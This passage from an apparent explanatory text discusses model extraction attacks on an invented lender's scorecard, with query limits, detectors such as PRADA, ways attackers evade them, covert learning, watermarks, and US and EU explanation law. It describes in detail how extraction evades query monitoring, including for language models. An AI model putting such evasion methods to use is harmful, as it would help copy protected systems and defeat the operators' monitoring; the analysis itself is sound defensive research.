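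The guarantee of differential privacy doesn't cover the decision rule. Suppose the noise added in private training changes the lender's weights from 6, 3 and 1 to 6.2, 2.9 and 1.1. The lender now decides with the new weights, so A's searches will find the ratio 6.2:2.9:1.1. Even an exact copy of the rule would not violate the guarantee, because differential privacy assumes that anyone may see the finished model.

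Oksuz and colleagues tried a simpler version against AUTOLYCUS by adding noise to the training data. The noise did not reduce extraction or significantly change the decision boundaries.

If the lender calculates an explanation only from a privately trained model, the model's privacy guarantee still covers the training records. Oksuz and colleagues attribute this result to Patel and colleagues in their survey. But many explanations also use other data, which the lender would have to protect separately. For example, the earlier attack on Shapley values revealed the averages of the lender's background cases, and training the scorecard privately would not protect those cases.

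Private training also doesn't protect the person who is applying now. A's application isn't in the training data, so the guarantee doesn't apply if someone steals her explanation and works out her payment history from it. Private training may also make the service worse for applicants. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments in which practical settings of DP-SGD made it harder to identify training records but substantially reduced the quality of both predictions and explanations. They also cite warnings that DP-SGD can move the decision boundary and make advice on how to get a better decision harder to follow.

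## Probing a live service, and slowing or detecting it

In most of the attacks so far, applicant A could file any application she liked and get an answer at once. Researchers can work this way because they usually attack models they host themselves or pay for by the query. At Google's 2016 price, A's 17 label-only queries would cost less than a cent. A real lender may ask for proof of identity and perhaps a fee with every application, and it takes much of its data from a credit file that the applicant can't edit.

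### What a query costs outside the laboratory

Suppose the invented lender charges $25 per application and accepts one per person per month. The 17 queries would then cost $425 and take one person 16 months. In many countries each application also adds a record to the applicant's credit file that other lenders can see and that may lower the applicant's score.

Checking applications against records limits probing more than the fee does. A can't claim that she missed a payment 19 months ago if her file shows that it was eight months ago. She can wait and apply later, but bisection also requires testing earlier dates. If she is declined 16 months after the missed payment and gets a review at 20 months, she can't go back and test 18. To find the exact month, she has to apply every month from now on, and she gets the review after 11 months.

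Her other features may change while she waits. If she reaches five years in her job during that time, she gains six points and gets her review after nine months instead of 11. Someone who attributes the whole improvement to the missed payment will overestimate the weight of a month by about a fifth.

Unused credit is the only feature she can both raise and lower, and raising it takes money. She owes $6,000 on a $10,000 credit limit, so to test 72 per cent unused credit she would have to pay back $3,200. She could also lie, but false statements on a loan application can be a crime, and these are easy to check.

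The table shows what is left of the earlier attacks if the lender accepts only A's true values.

| What the lender returns | Queries when A can choose every input | What her one true application reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Action label | 17 | She is below the review line |
| Label and ordered reason codes | 17 | Also that a month is worth at most 3.75 percentage points of unused credit, and a year at most ten |
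| Label and gradient, or losses relative to the maximum | 8 | All three weights |
| Label and nearest Euclidean counterfactual | 1 | The whole line between decline and review |

Verification therefore protects a lender that returns labels or codes, but does almost nothing for one that returns exact numbers.

### Answers pooled from many people

Nobody has to invent an application if enough real applicants share their letters. A standard result in learning theory gives an idea of how many it takes. Suppose a linear rule with d features produced the verdicts on n randomly chosen cases, and the attacker draws the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The expected share of errors on new cases from the same population is then at most

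(d + 1)/(n + 1).

Reducing the expected error on the decline line to 1 per cent takes 399 letters with three features and 3,099 with 30. A limit per person has no effect, as with a stolen letter, because each borrower has made only one honest application. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish the person who sends the query, the person the data describe and the attacker. Here the borrower sends the query and the collector is the attacker.

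The result assumes that the collector knows every feature as the lender recorded it and that the letters are a random sample, neither of which is likely in practice. People who were turned down may be more willing to share their letters. The remaining errors will mostly affect applicants near the decision boundary, who have the most use for a prediction.

A German campaign tried this on a large scale. In 2018 the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch started OpenSCHUFA to gather evidence about how SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, scored people. The campaign asked people to request their SCHUFA records and donate them. Each record contained the data SCHUFA held about the person and scores calculated for different industries. A few thousand people took part. Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and Der Spiegel analysed the donations in *Blackbox Schufa* (2018). They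 found that some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them, and that different versions of the score could rate the same person differently. They did not recover the formula. The donors had selected themselves, and the records did not all reflect one rule because several versions of the score were in use at once.

### Scores in mail headers, guesses at payment pages

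Querying a mail filter is much easier, because anyone can send an email. The public vulnerability record CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that wrote its scores into message headers. According to the record, someone could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier and use the copy to learn what kind of message scored well. Will Pearce and Nick Landers found the problem and presented it at a security conference in 2019. The record documents a working attack but doesn't include how many messages the copy required or how often it agreed with the filter. The attack as described depended on senders seeing the scores, which a filter doesn't need to reveal in order to deliver or block a message.

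Payment pages show how an attacker can combine answers from services that each reveal little. In *Does the Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) examined 389 popular shopping sites. The sites asked for different combinations of card details, and an attacker could learn from a refusal that a guessed detail was wrong. Many sites limited the number of attempts, but none could detect attempts made on other sites.

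The researchers used this method to recover card details, not a decision rule, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier. If one unknown detail has 60 possible values and another has 1,000, guessing both together can take 60,000 attempts, while confirming them one at a time takes at most 1,060. The numbers of possible values are added instead of multiplied when each detail is confirmed separately, as when A's searches handle one feature at a time.

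In the same experiment, Mastercard's network detected the guessing after fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread over many sites, but Visa's network did not detect it. A limit on attempts works only if whoever enforces it can see all the attempts together.

### Limits on the number of queries

A limit of three applications a year would stop A early. She would use them on her own case, the application with 100 per cent unused and the one with 70 per cent unused, and would know only that the line lies between 70 and 100. Six people cooperating would have 18 applications, one more than the full label-only attack needs. How well a limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to get another identity, and that is difficult at a bank but trivial for a free email account.

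The limit must also allow honest use. A mortgage broker may file hundreds of applications a month, so a limit that allows for this must be far above 17. The limit also doesn't restrict how many counterfactuals each reply contains.

### How PRADA recognises an attack

A service can look for patterns in queries instead of just counting them. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known method. It relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded space roughly follows a normal distribution, and it expects the same of honest customers' queries. An attacker's distances should look different because the attacker spaces queries deliberately.

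For every query, PRADA calculates the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that received the same verdict. To save memory, it compares the new query only with earlier ones that were far enough apart. A's search on unused credit produces the distances 30, 15, 8, 4, 1 and 1, which do not resemble a bell curve. PRADA then removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for normally distributed data. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a chosen threshold.

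The statistic needs a fair amount of data, so PRADA begins testing only once it has more than 100 distances. A's attack on the scorecard takes 17 queries, so it ends long before testing begins. Most of the equation-solving attacks by Tramèr and colleagues on two-class logistic models do too.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. The attacks included two of their own, T-RND and COLOR, and an older one by Papernot and colleagues. All three start with natural images and then create artificial ones. The table gives the number of queries made before PRADA raised an alarm.

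| Target and threshold for W | False alarms | Tramèr's attack | Papernot's attack | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

In most cases PRADA raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched from natural or random inputs to constructed ones. The switch came after 100 queries for digits, 430 for traffic signs and 5,000 for Tramèr's attack. PRADA detects the constructed queries, so the attacker keeps whatever they learned from the earlier ones.

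The false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent leaves out honest customers who send series of nearly identical pictures, as a self-driving car does when it approaches a sign. The distances between these pictures don't follow a bell curve either, so such customers set off many false alarms at the threshold that catches T-RND. A lender might have the same trouble with a broker who tries several loan amounts for one client.

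### How attackers escape it

Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and adds useless queries to restore the bell curve. They estimated that this takes three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack uses. The figure is a lower bound, because they calculated the distances needed but did not produce the queries, and several simple ways of producing them failed. A tenfold increase may be an obstacle for an attacker limited to thousands of queries. But Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA examines each customer separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can defeat it.

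Some attacks evade detection without disguising their queries. KnockoffNets sends ordinary photographs from an unrelated collection and trains a surrogate on the answers. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, shows that the distances between such photographs are about as close to a normal distribution as those between legitimate queries. PRADA flags mixtures of inputs with very different spacing, which an attacker who draws everything from one natural source doesn't produce.

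*Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a monitor for decision trees that uses the position of the queries instead. The service sets a margin around the tree's splits and tracks where each customer's queries fall relative to it. Path-finding sends many queries close to a split, and the monitor blocked it almost immediately. The evaluation also covered attackers who sent up to 40 random cover queries for every attack query, or who used leaked training data as cover, which looks much more like honest traffic. On the scorecard, the last few queries of every bisection would fall inside such a margin, but so would those of an honest applicant near the decision boundary who reapplies after paying off a little debt.

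### Testing all traffic together

If an attacker uses many accounts, the service can examine all incoming queries as one stream. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, do this for language models. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare a batch of new queries with batches of past honest ones. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

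(average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches).

The measure is around zero if both batches come from the same kind of traffic and grows as they differ. The service first compares honest batches with each other and sets the alarm at a level that only 5 per cent of these comparisons exceed, so it needs no examples of attacks.

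With 1,500 queries per batch, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3 per cent of honest batches and caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7 per cent of batches with one attack query in ten, and 59 per cent of those with one in 20. Smaller batches contain too little evidence. In a test on five kinds of traffic, with one attack query in 20, the detection rate was 74.4 per cent for batches of 1,500 and 1.2 per cent for batches of 100.

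The detector would probably not help the invented lender, because A's 17 queries would make up about 1 per cent of a batch of 1,500, well below the smallest share in the tests. It is useful against attacks that need a lot of data, such as copying a language model.

Liu and colleagues also ran PRADA in its original form on this text traffic. It flagged 51.6 per cent of honest customers and 49 per cent of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT, another detector designed for images, flagged 14.3 per cent of honest customers and 15 per cent of attackers. A lender therefore couldn't assume that either method would work on application forms, although these results don't contradict the earlier tests on images.

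### What staying hidden costs the attacker

A detector can succeed even when attackers evade it, if evasion makes their queries less useful. Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack on a classifier of film reviews. The attacker favoured queries that resembled honest traffic. In the hardest setting, where one query in 20 was an attack, this cut detection from 84 to 70 per cent. It also cut the surrogate's agreement with the target, from 78 to 70 per cent. Once attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, the detector still caught every batch. Liu and colleagues call these tests representative rather than exhaustive, and expect that a more determined attacker could do better.

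*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (October 2026) measures how much mathematical skill a small language model gains from a larger collection of answers. Among the campaigns that evaded every detector, the best achieved 42 per cent of the gain of an undisguised campaign. The experiment used one small model and one set of test problems, so the exact share is a poor guide to other cases.

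The trade-off is probably much better for someone attacking a scorecard. A language model has to be trained on the content of thousands of answers, so every wasted query is a loss. To extract a scorecard, A needs only a few well-placed answers, and she can hide them among as many ordinary applications as her budget allows.

An attacker can also corrupt a detector by slipping attack queries into the supposedly honest traffic used to calibrate it. When attack queries made up 1 per cent of that traffic, Liu and colleagues' detection rate in the hardest setting fell from 59.7 to 31 per cent. At 5 per cent, the detector raised an alarm on 62.7 per cent of honest batches. A service that keeps updating its baseline for normal traffic could therefore come to treat a slow attack as normal.

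### Covert learning: queries that no monitor can recognise

Detectors and evasions could keep improving in turn, and cryptographers have asked whether this contest has a limit. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) study someone who learns a function by querying it while an observer sees every query and answer. The learning is covert if the observer learns nothing beyond what they could learn from random labelled examples. Proving this requires showing that an efficient program with access only to such examples could produce a fake record of the session that no efficient observer could tell from the real one.

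Their method hides each query behind a mask. Suppose a lender asks four yes-or-no questions and declines an applicant if exactly one of the first and third answers is yes. The attacker wants the decision on 1000, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

1. The attacker submits two random applications, 0110 and 1011. The lender declines the first and approves the second.
2. The attacker combines them by writing 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101, and combines that with 1000 in the same way, which gives 0101.
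3. The attacker flips a random digit, here the last one, and submits 0100. The lender approves it.
4. Under this kind of rule, combining inputs combines their verdicts. The three submitted applications received one decline, an odd number, so the lender would decline 1000.

The flipped digit did no harm because the rule ignores the fourth question. Flipping the first or third digit would have made the conclusion wrong, so the method has to keep such noise rare. The observer sees only 0110, 1011 and 0100. With four questions it could try every combination, but with hundreds it would have to solve Learning Parity with Noise, a problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The task is to work out which digit positions were secretly selected, given many random strings and, for each, whether the selected digits add up to an odd or even number, when some of these answers are false.

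Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees of moderate size. The attacker can no longer decode each answer separately, but can combine many to find the main patterns in the rule. The guarantee here needs the stronger assumption that Learning Parity with Noise takes nearly exponential time to solve. Such assumptions are unproven, and Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) regard dependence on them as a drawback in *Covert Quantum Learning*, which develops related methods for learning from quantum data.

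In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) considers efficient defences that monitor a customer's queries to decide whether to keep answering. He proves that, if the assumption about Learning Parity with Noise holds, no such defence can both let honest customers through and stop everyone who is extracting a model as complex as a decision tree of moderate size.

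### How far the limit applies

Under the theorem, no monitor can guarantee security, but a monitor may still stop some attacks. The theorem assumes that honest customers' queries can look like random draws from a simple distribution, such as a fair coin toss for each question. In real applications, job history, missed payments and use of credit tend to go together, so a stream of random combinations would stand out. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can submit any input. It doesn't cover a lender that checks every application against a credit file, because that lender does more than observe queries.

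An attacker doesn't need covert learning to copy the scorecard undetected. Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning is meaningful only where random examples aren't enough to learn the rule efficiently, and the calculation with 399 letters showed that random examples are enough for a linear rule. An attacker can therefore submit only typical applications, in no particular order, and get a good copy without giving a monitor anything to detect. This takes more queries than bisection, which needed only 17.

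Using several accounts can make an attack easier to hide in theory as well. In *Locally Covert Learning*, Holmgren and Jawale (2023) spread the queries over k servers and require only that any k − 1 of them learn nothing useful by cooperating. They show how to do this efficiently for functions built from a small number of simple patterns. The servers correspond to companies that each answer some of the attacker's queries about the same rule, such as resellers of one fraud score. These companies would all have to share their records to detect the attack, as the payment sites would have had to.

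### Changing the rule

A lender that can't recognise an attack can try to make the attacker's results go out of date, for example by occasionally raising the threshold for review from 120 to 125 and later lowering it again. Each score in this range belongs to about 250 of the 27,775 possible applications, so an old copy of the decline line is still right for more than 95 per cent of all possible applications. If A knows that the threshold never moves by more than ten points, she can find the new one with five queries, because her weights are still correct.

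Changing the weights would make more work for her, but the lender can't choose them freely because they reflect how well each feature predicts repayment. A rule different enough to make an old copy useless will usually lead to worse loans. The lender could alternate between several models of similar quality. Such models tend to agree on clear cases and differ near the decision boundary.

Rotating the weights is more effective against slow attacks. If the weights change every six months, A's 16 months of monthly applications span three different rules. Letters collected over several years may not fit any single set of weights. Collectors would have to sort the letters by date and would have fewer for each version of the rule.

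Honest applicants also need time to act on an explanation. If the lender tells A that leaving 72 per cent of her credit unused would get her a review, she may need months to pay off $3,200. If the threshold has risen to 125 by then, the lender will decline her again when she reapplies with 120 points. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would then have to keep applying the old rule to everyone who holds an advice letter.

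### Marking a copy

A watermark may help the owner prove extraction later, though it doesn't prevent it. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Atli and colleagues (2019) propose one for prediction services. The service deliberately answers less than 0.5 per cent of queries wrongly and records those queries and answers. An attacker who trains a surrogate on the service's answers also trains it on these errors. If the owner later finds a suspicious model, they submit the recorded queries to it. An independently trained model is unlikely to repeat many of the errors, so a model that does is very probably a copy.

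A flexible neural network can memorise isolated false answers like these, but a linear surrogate can't, because a single flat boundary can't separate one exception from the cases around it. Fitting the surrogate to many answers also averages the errors away. A 17-query attack may not receive any false answers at all. If the lender falsifies one answer in 200, the chance that any of A's 17 is false is about 8 per cent. The watermark also gives one real applicant in 200 the wrong decision, which would be hard to defend for loans.

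The owner of a language model can place the mark in the wording of its answers, which isn't possible with a verdict such as "decline". An attacker can try to remove the mark by rewriting the answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests such marks against paraphrasing and against translation into French and back. It also measures how capable the copied model remains, since rewriting may destroy useful information along with the mark.

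Watermarks also work only if the owner can query the copy. A lender can query a rival's copy if the rival sells a scoring service, since the service has to be open to customers. But someone who copies the model to learn how to get a loan approved can keep the copy on a laptop, where the lender can't query it.

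## What the law requires, and the case for publishing the rule

A lender can't counter every extraction attack by disclosing less, because the law often gives declined applicants a right to reasons. US credit law, EU data protection law and the EU rules for online platforms each require a different minimum explanation, and each leaves a service with different defences.

### Reasons for a refusal of credit in the United States

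The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the people they turn down a statement of specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for one. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender would violate the regulation if it told applicant A only that her score was too low or that she didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

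The lender can leave out almost everything else. According to the official commentary published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the notice doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. A's lender can therefore name unused credit and the missed payment without disclosing the weights, the losses or the threshold. Congress seems to have wanted applicants to be told more than this. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history from 1976, according to which people would learn, for example, that the problem was their short residence in the area.

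Other parts of the commentary require lenders to reveal more. If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. This would cover the invented lender's extra rule, which refuses applicants with more than 90 per cent of their credit unused. A single letter to someone with 95 per cent unused would reveal that the rule exists, but not that the threshold is 90 per cent. If an application falls into a grey band and a human reviewer then declines it, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the review. An applicant who receives both kinds of reason can guess that the score was between 120 and 159.

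Free eligibility checks can fall under the same duty. If a lender evaluates someone's details and says it would not approve a loan, the commentary treats this as a refusal that requires a notice. So an online checker that returns "no" may have to give reasons to people who have paid nothing and filed no formal application, which makes querying much easier for an attacker.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that turns someone down partly because of a credit score based on a credit report to disclose the score (the section is reproduced in govinfo's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*). The lender must also give up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. The Act defines these factors as listed in order of importance. With exact scores, the attack on the invented scorecard needed four queries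 instead of 17, so disclosing a score can reveal more than giving reason codes does. But this mostly exposes the scoring formulas of credit bureaus and their suppliers, and an applicant can't freely choose the inputs to those formulas.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a model if it can't identify the specific reasons for the model's decisions, and that an algorithm's complexity is no excuse. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the official sample forms when none of its reasons fits. A passage of that circular reposted by Compliance Alliance adds that overly broad or vague reasons don't comply.

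CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice doesn't question the content of any of them, and SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the decision is not necessarily final. Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted, still requires specific reasons, so a lender with a neural network has the same duty as before, but it no longer has an official statement of how the agency would apply that duty to complex models.

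Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a Circular 2026-03 of May 2026 that would replace the withdrawn 2022 circular and has much the same message. Liput runs a company that sells risk management services, and no CFPB document seems to confirm that the new circular exists, so he may have been thinking of the 2022 one.

CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended other parts of Regulation B, those on disparate impact (practices that harm a protected group without any intent to discriminate), discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that fair housing groups and two analytics firms are challenging them in court, with written arguments running into January 2027. Declined applicants will still get their reasons in the meantime,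 but those reasons may be less useful to them in court, because a factor that unintentionally disadvantages one group no longer breaches the regulation for that reason alone.

### The European ruling on explanations and trade secrets

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The duty to provide it fell on Dun & Bradstreet because of an earlier ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

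In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union records what an expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the woman to receive. This included the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The firm would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. If the invented lender disclosed the same things, it would reveal its complete scorecard and a set of test cases.

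A firm that uses automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed understands which of her data it used and how, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An algorithm alone isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result.

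That last suggestion describes a counterfactual, and a single exact one can reveal the invented lender's whole line between decline and review. But the Court didn't ask for the nearest possible change or any particular distance measure. The lender could tell A that it would have reviewed her case if 75 per cent of her credit had been unused. This is true, since she would score 123, and it gives an attacker only one more labelled input. However, if she acted on this, A would pay back $300 more than she needed to on her $10,000 credit limit.

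If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, such as the weights in a lender's model, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access where it would compromise a business secret, and the Court found such a blanket exclusion incompatible with the GDPR.

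### Decisions that a human makes, and posts that a platform removes

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it may not cover an applicant whose case the lender sends to a human reviewer. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The system must belong to certain high-risk categories, and the decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These categories include credit scoring of individuals but not financial fraud detection. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

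The date from which people can use Article 86 is a little unclear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring. Article 86 isn't in the chapter that contains those duties, which suggests it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter. The cautious reading is that a borrower can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

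Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's post, or suspends their account, must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement covers the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the law or contract term that the post broke, and the ways to appeal. It has to be precise enough for the user to appeal effectively, but it doesn't have to include a score, weight or threshold.

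The duty doesn't apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as advertising that a network of fake accounts posts in bulk. This exception helps where extraction is easiest, because a spammer can send thousands of variants and compare the replies. But it is narrow, and doesn't obviously cover political bots or a single fraudulent post. It also depends on the classifier being right, so an honest shop whose posts look like spam may never learn why they disappeared.

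### Which defences remain lawful

The table applies these rules to the defences from the earlier sections. No court seems to have ruled on most of these defences, so the entries give only what the wording of the rules suggests.

| Defence | US credit notices | EU credit decisions under C-203/22 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit weights and exact losses | Allowed | Probably allowed if the person still learns how the lender used her data | Allowed |
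| List reasons alphabetically | Allowed for the lender's own reasons, but not for the key factors behind a credit-report score | Uncertain, because it hides how much each factor mattered | Allowed |
| Put several features under one code | Risky, since reasons must be specific | Risky, since the person must learn which data counted | Limited by the need for an effective appeal |
| Add true but irrelevant conditions | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
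| Randomise verdicts near the boundary | Hard to square with giving the actual reason | The explanation would have to mention it | Hard to square with giving the facts relied on |
| Give a rough counterfactual, or none | Allowed | A rough one is probably enough | Allowed |
| Limit queries or verify inputs | The notice rules don't prevent it | People may ask "at reasonable intervals" | The duty to give reasons doesn't prevent it |

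Random verdicts create a problem under Regulation B. Suppose applicant A scores 123, which would normally send her application to review, but the lender declines her because its random number generator flipped the verdict. Citing her unused credit and missed payment would be false, because the actual reason was the random flip.

Padding, the idea behind Faithful Defense, has a similar problem. The commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors a lender considered, and its list is meant to contain the principal ones. A condition that is true of A but made no difference to her case is a poor fit for that list. Adding noise to the codes is also risky, because the lender must not leave out a principal reason. If the lender added noise with a standard deviation of 12 points to A's losses before ranking them, her job would rank above the missed payment about 24 per cent of the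 time.

Limiting who may ask for reasons, and how often, seems legally safer than changing the content of the reasons. The lender can also require an applicant to request her reasons separately. This slows an automated attack slightly, but it affects every honest applicant.

### What is wrong with partial explanations

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to the kinds of explanation that these laws favour. Principal reasons and counterfactuals both include a few features and leave out the others. The recipient has to assume a lot about the rest of the rule, and about the world, to act on such an explanation.

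Their main objection is that a feature isn't an action. The lender may tell A that 72 per cent unused credit would get her a review. She takes a better-paid job, pays off $3,200 and reaches 72 per cent, but her years in the job drop from four to zero. Not counting any months that have passed, she has gained 32 points and lost 24. The lender declines her again with a score of 96, although every fact in its explanation was correct.

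Another problem is how to compare the sizes of different changes. A program can compare a year in a job with a percentage point of credit by looking at how both vary among applicants, but this doesn't measure how hard either change is for A. The changes also have effects outside the loan decision. If A empties her savings to pay off her card, she may pass the lender's test and have nothing left when her car breaks down. The paper adds that explanations of this kind usually assume a rule that stays the same over time, treats more of a good thing as better and has only two outcomes. The invented lender's review tier breaks the assumption of two outcomes, and the variant that declines people with more than 90 per cent of their credit unused breaks the assumption that more is better.

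This gives the lender a lot of discretion, because several counterfactuals may be true at once and the lender chooses which one A sees. It could steer her towards a change that suits its business, such as moving her card debt to one of its own loans. To choose well on her behalf, it would have to know a great deal about her life, which is uncomfortable when the explanation is supposed to respect her autonomy.

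Barocas and colleagues recognise that an explanation becomes more useful as it reveals more of the model. A could avoid the mistake with her job if she had a calculator that showed the result of any combination of changes. But such a calculator allows unlimited queries, and the labels from 17 queries are enough to copy the rule roughly.

### Reasons to keep a rule secret

The case for secrecy is strongest when a rule catches people through something they can easily change. If the invented lender published the 90 per cent limit in its rule against account takeovers, a fraudster would spend a little on each stolen account to pass. Honest borrowers would gain little from publication, since the rule catches few of them and a phone call could clear up their cases.

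The argument is weaker for ordinary credit risk, but it still applies. Instead of paying off $3,200 to reach 72 per cent unused credit, A could persuade her card company to raise her limit from $10,000 to about $21,430. If many applicants did this, the percentage of unused credit would predict repayment less well, and the lender would approve more bad loans.

Keeping a scorecard secret also has commercial value, because building a good one takes data and skilled work, and a rival who copies it saves that expense. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Publishing the weights would permanently end that protection.

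Keeping the rule secret works only against people who can't learn it another way. A broker who files hundreds of applications, or a fraudster with many identities, can learn much more than A can from her one letter, so the people a secret rule was meant to keep out may know it best. An old rule of thumb in security is that a system should stay safe even if its design becomes public, and a credit rule that depends on hidden thresholds doesn't meet that standard.

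### When applicants respond to the rule

Strategic classification studies what happens when people change their features in order to pass. In the basic model, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) in *Strategic Classification*, the deployer moves first and publishes a classifier f. A person with features x then chooses new features x′ to maximise

(the value of passing, if f accepts x′) − c(x, x′),

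where c is the cost of the change. The deployer wants its verdict on x′ to be right about the original x, so it has to choose f with these responses in mind. Hardt and colleagues show that a nearly optimal rule can be computed efficiently for some kinds of cost, while for others the problem is intractable.

For example, suppose 100 applicants have natural scores from 80 to 179, one at each score. Those with at least 120 will repay, and the others won't. For simplicity, the lender passes or declines each applicant, with no review tier. Passing is worth $400 to an applicant, each extra point costs $20, and buying points doesn't change whether anyone repays. Applicants who know the rule will therefore buy up to 20 points if they need them to pass, assuming those who would break even go ahead.

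If the lender publishes a threshold of 120, the 20 people with scores from 100 to 119 all buy enough points to pass, and the lender is wrong about 20 per cent of applicants. If it publishes 140 instead, everyone from 120 to 139 buys enough points to pass, but the person at 119 would have to pay $420 and gives up. The lender then makes no mistakes, even though it has published its full rule.

Reliable applicants with natural scores from 120 to 139 pay for this accuracy, spending a total of $4,200 on points that don't make them safer to lend to. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2019) shows that this burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group. For example, if a point costs some applicants $40, a reliable applicant in that group with a natural score of 125 can no longer afford to pass.

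Suppose the lender keeps the threshold of 140 secret, and applicants wrongly believe that it is 120. People from 120 to 139 see no need to do anything, while people from 100 to 119 pay for points. The lender declines everyone in both groups and is back to 20 errors.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this difference the price of opacity: the error rate under secrecy minus the error rate when everyone knows the rule. It can be bounded with a short argument. Let E be the group of people whose verdict changes because they have the wrong idea of the rule. There are only two verdicts, so each of them goes from a correct one to a wrong one or the other way round. If the published rule's error rate is err, at most that share of people can gain, so

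price of opacity ≥ P(E) − 2 × err,

where P(E) is the share of people in E. In the example, P(E) is 20 per cent and err is zero, so secrecy costs 20 percentage points. A rule built to withstand gaming is the kind most at risk, because it relies on good applicants knowing how far they have to go.

Publishing isn't always better than secrecy. If the lender secretly used 120 and nobody knew how to improve their score, the lender would make no errors and applicants would waste no money. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people form a belief from the cases they have seen and act on it. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends on what applicants believe, which the lender usually can't observe.

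### Telling people part of the rule

A lender can also reveal partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a deployer that can truthfully narrow down the possible classifiers without naming the one it uses. The paper shows that this can improve the deployer's accuracy, even though it helps people manipulate their features.

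In this example, the lender is committed to a threshold of 130, and the same 100 applicants think that 120, 130 and 140 are equally likely.

| What the lender reveals | Who gets the wrong verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold, 130 | 110 to 119 buy points and pass | 10 |
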